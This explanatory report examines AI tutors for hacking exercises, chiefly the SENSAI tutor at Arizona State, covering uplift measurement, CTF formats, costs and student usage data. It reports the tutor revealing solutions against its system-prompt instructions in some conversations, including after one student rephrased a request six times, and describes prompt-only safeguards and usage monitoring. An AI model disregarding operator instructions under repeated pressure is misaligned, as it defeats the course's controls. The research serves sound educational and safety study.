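# AI tutors for offensive security training: educational value and help to attackers

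## What is an AI hacking tutor, and why is it called dual-use?

An AI hacking tutor helps students learn offensive security, which means attacking computer systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. It runs on a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. When a student attacking a practice machine gets stuck and types a question, the tutor is designed to reply with an explanation, a hint or another question, but not the finished answer. Teachers have turned to these tutors partly because their courses have too few human mentors.

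People can also use the same lessons to break into systems without permission. People in the field therefore call the knowledge dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The label also fits networking textbooks and search engines, so by itself it is little help in judging a tutor's risk. Whether a tutor deserves more worry than those depends on what it adds for students and for criminals.

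### What permission does

The standard professional job in offensive security is the penetration test. The Computer Science Teachers Association's glossary describes it as an authorised, simulated attack by ethical hackers on an organisation's systems, networks or applications. The testers then report the weaknesses they found. During the test, they do much of what a criminal hacker would do, often with the same tools.

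The law distinguishes testers from intruders by whether they have permission. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". Neither rule depends on skill, and a tester can get the necessary permission through a valid contract.

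Permission can be disputed even when testers have been hired to do the work. On 11 September 2019, officers in Iowa arrested two professional penetration testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who were testing the security of a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired their employer to do this kind of work, but the two men went to jail on burglary charges, with bail at $100,000, and prosecutors didn't drop the case until the end of January 2020, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, write that the Iowa judiciary had authorised physical testing at five locations. The arrest came just after six law enforcement officials had told them they were free to go, according to Diaz (2026), in *Settlement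 in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, who puts the January 2026 settlement at $600,000. The settlement ended their lawsuit without a judgment on who was right. The testers' defence depended entirely on who had authorised the work, which nobody could have determined from their behaviour in the building.

Students seldom face this problem, because they already have permission to attack the machines in their exercises. The owners set up those machines for that purpose.

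### One exercise, from description to flag

Most of these exercises are in the capture the flag (CTF) format. A CTF is a security exercise or contest in which solving a challenge reveals a secret text, the flag, as proof of the solution. The hacker conference DEF CON has hosted a well-known contest since 1996, and universities have since adopted the format in their courses. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) describes one such course at Arizona State University, where these challenges make up 80% of the grade. Each challenge in that course consists of a task description and a small self-contained Linux computer with a flag hidden inside it. The descriptions give less detail and direction as the challenges get harder.

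In a made-up web security challenge, a student reads that a small website is running on the practice machine and that the flag is stored somewhere visitors should not be able to read. The student looks at how the site behaves, guesses what mistake its author made, and tests the guess. Most guesses fail, and sometimes an hour's work produces only an error message. Eventually one works, and the flag appears as a line of text in a format the student recognises. The student pastes it into the course platform, which checks it and marks the challenge complete.

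A large part of the format's appeal is that no teacher has to judge the work. Flags usually begin and end with published text so that students can recognise them, and many organisers fill the middle with random characters so that nobody can guess it. However, a flag does not show how the student got it.

*CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), written for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two main forms of contest. In a Jeopardy contest, named after the quiz show, teams solve separate puzzles in roughly any order and collect points for each flag. One team's success does not block another's, so even the weakest team has something to do. In an Attack-Defence contest, each team tries to break into other teams' live systems while repairing the flaws in its own. Teams typically score points at regular intervals for every machine they control at that moment. The rules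 usually require services to stay running, since otherwise the easiest defence would be to switch everything off. Organisers put the machines on a private network to keep the attacks away from outsiders, and players must still attack only targets that are in scope. Beginners tend to do badly in Attack-Defence contests because a strong team can lock them out early. Jeopardy is by far the more common form, and the Arizona State challenges resemble it.

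The two forms also differ in what success proves. On a puzzle machine, nobody watches for intruders or repairs the flaw during the attack. For this reason, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND, that tests of AI's offensive abilities should now include active defenders. A solved puzzle is decent evidence that a person or an AI system can find and use a planted weakness, but much weaker evidence that they can break into a company that is watching for attacks.

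### Explaining, answering and acting

Someone stuck on such a puzzle can get three kinds of help from AI. An AI tutor guides the learner through the exercise without simply giving the answer. A chatbot answers the person's questions in text, within the limits its maker sets, and leaves any action to the person. An agent works toward a goal by running commands and tools itself over many steps.

In the example of the student and the website, the tutor might ask what the student has tried and how the site responded. If asked for a solution, a chatbot would write one, and the student would copy it across, hit an error, paste the error into the chat and try again. An agent could do the copying and retrying on its own, without the student present.

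The same model can play each of these parts. The Arizona State tutor ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with instructions to act as a Socratic mentor, teaching by asking questions. Tompkins and colleagues also gave it no access to the solutions. A model becomes a tutor mostly through choices about what instructions and information to give it, and a student who dislikes those choices can use a general chatbot instead.

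A few years ago, chatbots sometimes acted as tutors without anyone intending it, because they could explain a puzzle but not solve it. In a 2023 case study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the student intern Lisa Lam tried ChatGPT on beginners' puzzles. It explained the Caesar cipher, a simple code that shifts each letter along the alphabet, but failed to decode one after several attempts. That limit is gone, so an AI tutor now holds back the answer only if someone chooses to make it do so. In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's CTF challenges to Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, and it solved each one in under an hour.

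The line matters for learning because students are meant to learn from the effort. If an agent finds the flag, the student completes the challenge but may learn nothing. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, faced this problem when they organised a contest that allowed AI. They sorted entries into human-in-the-loop work, autonomous agents and hybrids of the two, because they couldn't tell from a flag whether the model or the person steering it deserved the credit. Teams had to submit their conversation logs or a record of the agent's steps. A team got no score for a challenge if its record jumped to a correct flag without the work that should lead up to it.

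The risk of misuse depends on how much work the tool leaves to the human. Someone attacking a system with a chatbot must still run the commands, interpret the output and notice when the advice is wrong. People with little training often fail at these tasks, so the remaining work is a barrier. An agent does most of that work itself. A tutor leaves the user more to do than a chatbot does, and it is slower and more irritating for anyone who only wants the result, so it doesn't suit a criminal in a hurry. A good tutor is more useful to a patient criminal, because users keep the skills they learn even if a company later cuts off their access.

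### Dual-use help and its baseline

*Beyond the Flag* (Le, Dinh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs) in schools, uses "dual-use" for skills that serve both defensive and offensive purposes, and concludes that ethics has to be taught alongside the technical skills. The concern is sound, but for AI hacking tutors the distinction that matters is between attacks with permission and attacks without it, since a penetration tester's work is offensive but legitimate.

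An AI system has difficulty telling legitimate dual-use questions from harmful ones because a question about a flaw in a practice website can match, word for word, a question about the same flaw in a hospital's website. Legality depends on authorisation and on what the person knows, and the question may mention neither. A tutor inside a course platform has an advantage over a general chatbot because it can see the practice machine the student is working on, but it cannot see where the student uses the knowledge after leaving the platform.

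Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than they would with the other resources available to them, which are called the baseline. Suppose 200 people of similar ability attempt the same exercise. Of the 100 who are allowed to use a search engine, 30 succeed, and of the 100 who are allowed to use AI, 40 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, not 40, because 30 of the people in the AI group would have succeeded with a search engine. A headline such as "40% of novices hacked the system with AI" would be true, but it would overstate AI's contribution fourfold.

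Uplift depends on the baseline. If 40 in a hundred people succeed with AI, 30 with a search engine and 10 with no outside help, AI gives an uplift of 10 points over the search engine and 30 over no help. The measured uplift also depends partly on chance. With a hundred people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a 10-point gap runs from AI lowering the success rate by about 3 points to raising it by about 23.

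The raw success rate of people using AI can be misleading without a comparison group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model a procedure for working with viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In groups of that size, the gap is about one person, and the trial found no significant difference.

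Choosing a fair baseline is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that control groups often keep basic internet access. Search engines now include AI in their results, and participants can use a chatbot at home. AI help in the control group usually makes uplift look smaller than it is. If 5 of the 30 successes in the invented example came from people who used AI and would otherwise have failed, the true baseline is 25 and the uplift is 15 points.

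The word "uplift" also has competing meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several: a RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute uses the word in relation to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. The paper prefers "treatment effect" because "uplift" presumes an improvement. The effect can be negative, as when a confident wrong answer leads people to pursue an approach that doesn't work.

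### Finishing, learning and misuse

People discussing AI tutors often confuse three questions: whether the learner finished the exercise, whether the learner can now do similar exercises alone, and whether a malicious person gained something they could not have gotten otherwise. They can easily mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another.

Suppose the 200 people return a week later and do a new exercise of the same kind without AI. Twenty-eight people in the search-engine group solve it, compared with 22 in the AI group. AI would then have raised completion by 10 points but lowered unaided performance by 6. The second test could just as well have favoured the AI group, since the first result does not determine the second. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a well-measured effect on a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the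 wrong question", and makes the general point that higher scores with AI need not mean more human skill.

Misuse needs a separate test, because a criminal may get what he wants without learning anything. To test for this, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to AI and compared how the two groups did on the same offensive tasks. This measures uplift properly, against a baseline, but it still uses participants in place of attackers and practice systems in place of real victims.

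The baseline for a real attacker also includes other people's ready-made attack code and every other model the attacker can reach. If the same 40 people would have reached the flag with a general chatbot, AI as a whole has an uplift of 10 points, but the tutor has none compared with that chatbot. The first figure is relevant to a government worried about AI and crime, while the second is relevant to a university deciding whether to add a tutor to its course, at least for the misuse side of its decision.

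An average effect near zero across a group can hide a large gain for a few of its members. A teacher can reasonably plan around the typical student, but a security agency has to consider the one person in a hundred who can produce a working attack only with the tutor's help.

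## How does an AI tutor for hacking exercises work?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise gives very little feedback. A student who is one typo away from the flag sees the same failure as a student who has misunderstood the whole problem. Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Cybersecurity Education* that such exercises rarely show a stuck beginner what to try next, and that students often need sustained help from a mentor to finish them.

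Mentors who can give that help are scarce. Arizona State University requires every computer science major to take its introductory cybersecurity course, so roughly 600 to 1,000 students enroll each term. The course runs on pwn.college, a free platform that its teachers built and opened to the public in 2020. By November 2025, more than 50,000 people had solved at least one challenge there, and about a tenth of them came from the university.

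These learners had some help before AI. Volunteers on the platform's Discord server, a public chat, often answered within minutes. But the course forbids students to post their code or solutions there, so volunteers had to diagnose problems without seeing the code. Teaching assistants could look at the code, but only during office hours and only for enrolled students. Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili (2025) report in *SENSAI* that even at workshops with a human tutor in the room, many learners took their questions to the AI because they thought them too simple to bother a person with. SENSAI is also the name of the tutor the three researchers built for pwn.college. Its main feature is that it can see what the student is working on.

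### One question, from the terminal to the reply

Suppose a student is writing a short program in assembly language, which a processor runs almost directly. When it won't build and the terminal shows an error, the student opens the chat window and asks what went wrong.

The practice computer runs on pwn.college's servers, where monitoring tools in the Linux kernel record everything that appears in the terminal and register every change to the student's files. When the student asks a question, SENSAI collects the recent terminal output and the file the student last saved, so the student doesn't need to paste in the error or the program. It adds the exercise description, the earlier messages in the conversation and the system prompt (a standing set of instructions), then sends everything to the language model as one long piece of text.

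The model first works through the problem in a passage the student never sees, a step Nelson and colleagues added because earlier research found that it improves answers. Then it writes the reply, which in this case might point to the line that caused the error and ask what the student thinks that line does. SENSAI runs no commands itself, so the student has to edit the program and try again. If that fails too, SENSAI sends the model the new error and the new version of the file with the student's next question. To save money, it doesn't resend old snapshots, so the model gets the whole conversation but only the current state of the work. The conversation starts over when the student moves to another challenge or restarts the current one.

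The system prompt instructs the model to ask Socratic questions, decline requests unrelated to the current challenge, and, when unsure, send the student to the Discord server, since a wrong answer could do more harm than no answer. The platform has since replaced GPT-4o, and pwn.college's *Syllabus* (2026) for the autumn introductory course describes SENSAI as a GPT-5.6 instance.

### What each choice costs

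An AI tutor that can read the student's work can catch details the student doesn't mention. In one session, a student pasted in part of a Python error message and left out the line that showed the fault, as beginners often do. An experienced volunteer on Discord couldn't work out the problem, but SENSAI could because it had access to the terminal, which still contained the missing line.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how long learners took to solve a challenge after their last message to the tutor:

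| Terminal or file activity during the session | Median time to solve | 65th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| New activity before every message | 3 min 55 s | 10 min 59 s |
| Some activity | 7 min 5 s | 30 min 24 s |
| None | 7 min 20 s | 48 min 14 s |

They conclude that the tutor makes good use of what it sees. That may be right, but the comparison also separates more active learners from less active ones. Someone who runs a new command before every question would probably finish sooner with any tutor, or with none. At the median, sessions with some activity did barely better than sessions with none, which is some evidence against the idea that the tutor's view of the work is what matters. A better test would randomly hide the terminal from the model without changing how the learners work.

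When the terminal is empty, the model tends to respond as if the exercise contains a security flaw, because the system prompt describes a learner who must manipulate a program to reach the flag. Many of the basic exercises have no flaw and only require the student to write a small program or send a particular kind of network message. A student who partly understands the exercise can correct the tutor, but a beginner may follow its mistaken advice.

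The tutor also raises a privacy concern, because each question normally sends part of the student's screen to an outside company. Tompkins and colleagues, who followed 309 students using SENSAI in spring 2025, turned off model training on this data, and the practice computers held no student records. Students could also turn off the sharing, but they did so partway through only 4.7% of conversations.

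The tutor's hints would probably be more accurate if it had the official solution. Nelson and colleagues left the solution out because they expected students on a security course to try to trick the model into revealing anything hidden. They put facts that would help the tutor and were safe for students to know in the exercise description, where everyone could read them. Without the solution, the model cannot check its hints against a correct answer. In one exchange, it invented a simplified set of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It told a learner that the platform used this set and gave the number for one of the calls.

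Withholding the solution also protects less now that AI can often solve such exercises on its own. Even without AI, students can sometimes find complete answers in the platform's archive, which holds years of recorded debugging sessions and chat threads. Nelson and colleagues removed or trimmed several of the archived videos because they were "too helpful".

Sending doubtful cases to people only works if the model can detect that a case is doubtful, and it gave no warning when it invented system calls. People are also slower to help. Learners who first went to SENSAI solved their challenge in a median of 23 minutes, compared with 1 hour 43 minutes for those who first asked on Discord. The developers acknowledge that this gap partly reflects differences in who used each source, since learners may have taken harder questions to Discord after the tutor had failed to help them.

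Students lose very little when SENSAI declines unrelated requests, because they can easily use a general chatbot instead. The introductory course lets students use general chatbots to learn concepts but not to get help with a specific challenge, which is what SENSAI is for. For the advanced course, pwn.college's *Syllabus* (2026) also forbids students to use agents on the challenges.

The model doesn't always follow these instructions. Tompkins and colleagues classified the tutor's last reply in 379 conversations, drawn mainly from popular, straightforward exercises where a leaked solution would be easiest to spot. In 14.5% of the conversations, that reply gave away the solution. The tutor sometimes answered similar questions with a solution and sometimes with a hint. The researchers think the figure is slightly too high because students tend to stop asking once they have what they want,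 but it also leaves out solutions given earlier in a conversation.

Only 2% of those last replies were probing questions, the method specified in the system prompt. In most, SENSAI told the student what to do next or broke the problem into steps. The share of probing questions across all replies is probably higher, since conversations seldom end on a question, but in practice SENSAI seems to patiently guide students more than it questions them.

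### What keeps the tutor inside the exercise

A student who gets the tutor to give them a solution has cheated on homework, which is mainly a problem for the university. SENSAI's developers designed it mostly to prevent cheating, but several of their choices also limit help with unauthorised attacks.

Some of these limits don't depend on how the model behaves. SENSAI collects information about the user's work only from the practice computer. To get help with a real target, a user would have to describe it or copy in the details by hand, and would lose the tutor's main advantage over an ordinary chatbot. The tutor also can't act on the target, because it produces only text.

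The platform also records how students use SENSAI, and course staff can monitor this. pwn.college tells students that if staff notice something concerning, they will typically talk to the student first. Staff can identify students because they link their accounts to their university ID numbers. This protection is much weaker for the public, who make up nine-tenths of the platform's learners, because anyone can open an account under a made-up name and staff can then trace questions only to a username. Logging may deter someone from asking a question, but it doesn't block the reply.

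The other limits are only instructions in the system prompt, such as the one to decline questions about unrelated systems. Nelson and colleagues describe no separate filter that would catch such a question if the model answered it anyway. The model's maker has its own safeguards and rules, which also cover products that other organisations build on the model. It is unknown how often SENSAI answers questions about outside systems. The 14.5% figure is about a different instruction, but it gives little reason to treat any instruction in the prompt as a firm barrier.

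Tompkins and colleagues saw no systematic attempts to get around the tutor's instructions. Students who wanted a solution mostly asked again, with growing frustration. The researchers suggest that combining the instructions with light auditing of questions could be enough in practice. This seems reasonable for cheating, but the study is weak evidence about misuse. Everyone in it was an enrolled student who had agreed to let researchers read the conversations, and a person planning a crime would presumably not take part.

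### What it costs to run

In about a year, 2,742 people used SENSAI, exchanging 178,074 messages with it in 15,413 sessions. Using the model cost $1,979, or about 72 cents per user and 1.1 cents per message. If half of the messages were the tutor's replies, each reply cost about 2.2 cents. Nelson and colleagues compare the total to the cost of a single undergraduate teaching assistant, who could not have helped nearly as many people.

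About 80% of the money went to input, the text that SENSAI sends to the model. This input includes the terminal output and files, so the tutor's most useful feature, reading them, is also one of its more expensive. Cost was one reason the developers left out lecture transcripts and other course material, which might have improved the answers.

The cost per user varies widely around the average of 72 cents, because many people tried the tutor only briefly. The 309 students in the 2025 study sent an average of 461 questions each in one semester. At 2.2 cents a reply, that would come to about $10 per student, or 14 times the overall average. This is still cheap, but a university that budgets 72 cents per student for a required course may spend much more than it planned. Neither figure includes the cost of servers or of the people who maintain the platform.

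Forty-two of SENSAI's 2,742 users volunteered to answer a survey, and 78% of the respondents agreed that the tutor was useful. They found it easier to reach than a human tutor but less helpful. Because so few users chose to respond, the favourable rating may reflect who they were more than how useful SENSAI is.

### Small models and hints that a teacher approves

A college can also run a tutor without paying an AI company or sending it student data. *EDUHints*, by Wolff, Weiss and colleagues, describes a hint system for EDURange, another platform for security exercises. The hint system uses Phi-3-mini, an openly available Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model is small enough to run on a machine with eight processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, about the same as an ordinary laptop.

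In this design, only the teacher uses the model. The teacher watches the students' chat messages and command logs, picks a student who seems stuck, and requests a hint. The system then retrieves that student's recent activity and adds it to the model's instructions, along with a short summary of the exercise if the teacher has supplied one. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, can make up for some of what a small model lacks. The teacher reads the hint, edits it if necessary, and sends or discards it.

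Wolff and colleagues chose this arrangement because they feared that students with their own AI tool would come to depend on it and stop talking to their teachers. It also has the strictest protection against misuse of these designs. Learners can't query the model, so they can't ask it about someone else's network, and a person reads every hint before it goes out.

The drawback is that hints are slow to arrive. In one class the model took an average of 38 seconds to write a hint, and a person then had to review it. About 60 students took part in three one-hour classroom tests, and 15 of them received hints. More of those 15 agreed than disagreed that the hints were clear and relevant, but opinion was mixed on whether the hints had solved the problem. The reviewer was a developer with limited knowledge of security, who edited the hints for length and grammar and dropped off-topic ones. A security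 teacher might have caught more mistakes, but these courses are short of security teachers' time.

The classroom tests also ran on a rented Google server, to avoid complications with the colleges' own computer systems. The design allows student data to stay on the teacher's machine, and Wolff and colleagues have tried this on local hardware, but not yet with a class.

### Tutors on commercial training platforms

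Companies that sell security training have added similar assistants. In 2025, TryHackMe presented its assistant, Echo, in *How AI Is Changing the Way We Learn Cybersecurity (Introducing Echo)*. OffSec offers its assistant, KAI, on two courses, including its penetration testing course PEN-200. Enterprise customers get an enhanced version that covers all of OffSec's learning modules.

Hack The Box launched a trial version of its tutor, HTB Coach, in June 2026. The company's *Bringing AI-augmented learning to your cyber journey* (2026) describes a tool that explains concepts, summarises the material, sets quizzes and has access to the section the learner is reading. This gives it less information than SENSAI has, because the course text can show what the learner is supposed to do but not what has gone wrong.

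The companies handle solutions differently. The chatbot in Immersive Labs' *AI In-Lab Assistant* gives hints on the tasks in a practice lab without direct answers, much like SENSAI. A separate Hack The Box assistant for business customers draws on more than 600 write-ups, according to Hack The Box's *Build threat-aligned learning plans in minutes with HTB's AI assistant*. In this field, a write-up is normally a step-by-step solution to a challenge. An assistant with access to these should make fewer things up than SENSAI does, but it also has the material that SENSAI's developers decided to withhold.

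Most of the controls the companies advertise protect the customer's data. Immersive Labs keeps customers' custom labs out of its AI service and gives the service no access to customer data. Hack The Box may use data from Coach to train its models, though administrators of business accounts can switch Coach off for everyone. OffSec's *AI Powered Learning Tools for Enterprise Teams FAQ* describes a similar switch for KAI. These controls are useful to an employer worried about leaks but do little about a learner who asks for help with an attack.

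Hack The Box also advises users not to type confidential material, such as internal network configurations and private keys, into Coach. The company evidently expects some learners to enter details of real networks. Most of them will be employees trying to apply a lesson at work, but an intruder would have the same kind of details. Hack The Box does not name the model behind Coach, so customers can't look up the model's published safety tests to learn how it would respond.

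## How do students use an AI tutor, and does it help them finish the exercises?

The fullest record of how students use an AI hacking tutor comes from Arizona State's introductory course, where Tompkins and colleagues logged what students asked SENSAI in spring 2025. The course assigned 396 challenges in nine modules, starting with basic Linux commands and ending with flaws in compiled programs. Of the 720 enrolled students, 309 took part in the study. They sent the tutor 142,526 queries about 383 of the challenges, a median of 358 per student.

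About three-quarters of participants said they had known little or nothing about cybersecurity before the course, and about the same share used AI to solve problems at least two or three times a week. The study included only students who volunteered, used the tutor at least once and completed an end-of-semester survey, so it leaves out anyone who avoided the tutor or dropped the course early. The participants were probably not just the keenest students, because their course results had much the same spread as those of the whole class.

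### What students ask

Two researchers labelled samples of the queries by hand until they agreed on a set of categories. They then checked that labels from GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, closely matched their own, and used the model to label the full set.

| Purpose of the query | Share of queries | A student's example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and fixing work | 34.7% | "is my [jump] table implementation correct" |
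| Giving the tutor information | 21.8% | "output.txt is empty after i run the command" |
| Carrying out a step | 17.2% | "how would i send a curl command with a header" |
| Getting unstuck | 13.3% | "How should I start this assignment" |
| Understanding a concept or the challenge | 7.8% | "what is exit code -4" |
| Asking for the full solution | 3.5% | "give correct commands pleaseee" |
| Other | 1.7% | "how can i request an extension for the assignment" |

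Students mostly used the tutor to fix work they had already started. Two-thirds of the queries in the largest category were requests to debug something, often with an error message pasted in. More than a fifth of all queries only gave the tutor information, although SENSAI already had access to the student's terminal and files. Students may not have realised this, or the tutor may have been missing something they thought important.

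The 7.8% for understanding looks low for a teaching tool. Students can learn a concept from a reply about a bug, and a good human assistant often explains the concept while fixing the bug. But according to Tompkins and colleagues, the tutor often explained the concept only when students explicitly asked.

Surveys can make conceptual use look more common than query logs do, because they count students instead of queries. *Malware analysis education meets LLMs* (2026) surveyed 37 students on university courses in analysing malicious software. Of these, 59.4% said they used language models to understand course content better, and 70.2% used them for assignments and labs. A student who asked one conceptual question and ninety-nine debugging questions would count fully toward the 59.4%, but would add only one conceptual query in a hundred to the Arizona State data.

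The 3.5% for full solutions comes to about 16 requests per student over the semester. The share was below 3% in each of the first three modules and above 3% in each of the last six, as the challenges got harder. It also depends on what counts as a solution request, since a student who asks "what do I do next?" at every step can get a full solution without requesting one. The researchers tried to count such sequences of questions as solution requests, but they had to guess what the student wanted.

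SENSAI usually resisted when students asked for the answer, but repeated requests sometimes worked. One student working on a cryptography challenge asked for the commands six times, with slightly different wording, until the tutor had revealed enough to solve it. The researchers checked a sample of final replies for leaked solutions. Eleven of those replies followed a direct request for the solution, and five of the 11 gave it. Eleven replies are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that the instruction to withhold answers was least effective when it was most needed, after a student had asked directly for the solution.

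People ask for much more help when the assistant isn't a tutor and they have a time limit. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 players at a 24-hour university contest a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models. Beforehand, 80% of the players expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and many expected to refine ideas with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". This pattern had a prevalence of 38%, compared with an average of 16% for the more collaborative patterns.

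The 38% from Tang and colleagues is a share of whole tasks, while the 3.5% from Tompkins and colleagues is a share of single queries. Someone who hands over a task in the first message and then pastes in nine errors has delegated the entire task, but only one message in ten asks for the solution. The contest players also had no course to pass and no teacher reading their messages. So the two groups do differ, but by less than the gap between the percentages, and the tutor's instructions explain only part of the difference. The Arizona State students who most wanted answers could also have asked a general chatbot. The course rules forbade this, but the researchers couldn't check, and a few students admitted in the survey that they had switched to other language models.

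Delegating didn't work especially well for the weakest contest players. Some of them submitted the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues report that this succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novice AI users' tasks overall. People probably do this on the challenges they find hardest, which would explain part of the difference. One player with no experience in any of the contest's subjects instead repeatedly asked for information and used it in the next task. That player solved several challenges and finished second among the players with no experience.

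### Short, reactive and proactive conversations

Tompkins and colleagues also looked at whole conversations, because single queries show little about how a student works through a problem. Of the 25,261 conversations, 53.7% were what the researchers called short, meaning they contained three queries or fewer. In a typical short conversation, a student asks how to do a particular step, perhaps reports an error, and leaves.

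They sorted the longer conversations with a mixture hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each query reflects an unobserved goal, such as finding a bug or working out where to begin. Each goal makes some kinds of query more likely than others, and after every query the student either keeps the same goal or moves to a new one. The model estimates the probabilities of both the queries and the changes of goal from the order of the query categories. The researchers tried two, three and four groups of conversations, each with its own set of probabilities, and two groups gave the best result.

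In one group of conversations, labeled reactive, students tend to start out confused or with something broken, give the tutor their work and wait for it to find the problem. One student on a text-encoding challenge asked, "can you check input.py and see if my code is correct". The tutor suggested a fix. The student asked how to make it, then asked the tutor to check the file again, and twice reported that it wasn't working. Once a reactive conversation reached a stage dominated by debugging, the next query had a more than 93% chance of staying in that stage.

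In the other group, proactive conversations, the student directs more of the discussion. A student on a similar challenge explained that the password so far seemed to match but the program still rejected it. After two exchanges, the student proposed a cause, asking "is it because there is an endline?", and then immediately asked how to fix it. In the debugging stages of proactive conversations, the chance of staying in the same stage was between 48% and 83%, so students moved more freely between checking, building and understanding.

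The names describe conversations, and the same student often had both kinds. The model classified about three-quarters of the long conversations with at least 70% confidence. Some of the rest are probably in the wrong group, which would tend to make the two styles look more alike than they are.

### How often the challenge got finished

Tompkins and colleagues then compared how often each style of conversation went with a completed challenge:

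| Style | Share of conversations | Completion rate | Odds of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 53.7% | 94.6% | 17.5 |
| Proactive | 22.5% | 90.7% | 9.8 |
| Reactive | 23.8% | 87.5% | 7.0 |

Completion was high for every style. Across all the conversations, the rate works out at about 92%.

The last column is there because studies like this one usually report results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For reactive conversations, the odds of completion are 87.5 divided by 12.5, or 7.0, meaning seven completions for every failure. For short conversations, they are 94.6 divided by 5.4, or about 17.5. Dividing 7.0 by 17.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.40.

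An odds ratio of 0.40 means that the odds are 60% lower. It is tempting to read this as a 60% lower chance of finishing, which would be badly wrong. The chance fell from 94.6% to 87.5%, or by about 7 percentage points. When nearly everyone succeeds, a modest change in the success rate produces a large change in the odds. (The failure rate did more than double, from 5.4% to 12.5%, and a teacher who worries about the students left behind might reasonably care more about that.)

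The researchers estimated an odds ratio for each module using a model that accounts for differences in student ability. Reactive conversations had significantly lower odds of completion than short ones in eight of the nine modules, with ratios from 0.27 to 0.61. The Linux module had one of the two lowest ratios, 0.27, but completion rates for the three styles there differed by less than one percentage point because about 99% of conversations were associated with a completed challenge. By the final module, the overall completion rate had dropped to 80.4% and the gap between styles had grown to 14.3 percentage points.

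Reverse engineering, where students work out how a program behaves without its source code, was the exception. The practice programs in that module gave unusually specific error messages, for instance that an image had the wrong width. Students didn't have to guess why an attempt had failed, so pasting the error into the chat and trying the suggested fix may have worked well.

The evidence that proactive conversations help students finish exercises more often than reactive ones is weak. Completion rates did not differ significantly between the two styles in any single module. Computer architecture came closest to a significant difference, with an odds ratio of 1.45 in favour of the proactive style (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.12). Averaged over all nine modules, the ratio was 1.27 (1.06 to 1.51), which is significant and would raise a completion rate of 87.5% to about 90%. Tompkins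 and colleagues treat the average as only modest support because the effect of style varied between modules.

### Whether the style or the tutor made the difference

This evidence doesn't show that keeping conversations short helps students. A student who has forgotten one command option asks one question, while a student who has misunderstood the whole challenge keeps asking. Conversation length therefore depends partly on how much trouble the student is having, and short conversations may reflect easier problems. Comparing conversations within a module removes some of the differences in difficulty, but challenges within a module also vary.

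The comparison between proactive and reactive conversations is fairer because both kinds are long, but stronger students may ask more focused questions and would have finished more challenges anyway. To test this, the researchers compared different students and also compared each student's own conversations, and both comparisons showed a difference. Students whose long conversations were half proactive were about 3.1 percentage points more likely to finish a challenge than students whose long conversations were a quarter proactive. The same student was about 1.3 points more likely to finish a challenge with a proactive conversation than with a reactive one.

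The 1.3-point figure is the better guide to what a change of style might achieve. It is small, and may still be too high, because the same student can know a lot about web servers and very little about cryptography, and will probably ask sharper questions and finish more challenges on the familiar topic. To find out whether the style itself helps, researchers would have to train randomly chosen students in how to ask questions and see whether they finish more challenges than the others.

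The study provides even less evidence on whether the tutor helps at all. Every student in the course could use SENSAI, so there was no comparison group without it. The completion rate among tutor conversations was 92%, but nobody knows how many of those challenges the students would have finished with the course's other sources of help.

The closest evidence on whether the tutor helps students finish the exercises is a comparison of grades. For each module, Tompkins and colleagues compared students who had at least two conversations with the tutor to those who had one or none. The more active users' grades were 0.2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +2.1), so they found no measurable advantage.

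That result is disappointing, but the tutor may still have helped. Students look for help when they are struggling, so without the tutor the active users might have earned lower grades than the light users. Light users could also get help from teaching assistants and the course's Discord server. If the tutor was about as good as those, the two groups would get similar grades. A cheap tutor that good would still be worth having at a university that can't afford more assistants.

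The earlier work on SENSAI has the same gap. Nelson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the tutor had brought "significant improvements in student problem-solving efficiency and satisfaction". They based the efficiency claim on people solving a challenge sooner in more active sessions than in less active ones, and sooner after starting with SENSAI than after starting with Discord.

The comparison with Discord drew on 1,901 Discord users and 29,934 Discord sessions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But people chose where to ask for help, and 424 learners had used both. Neither comparison includes learners who had no access to the tutor. Speed is also an awkward measure for a tool meant to make students think, because a tutor that gave away every answer would score very well. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows how well the tutor gets people unstuck, not necessarily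 how well it teaches.

### What the students thought of it

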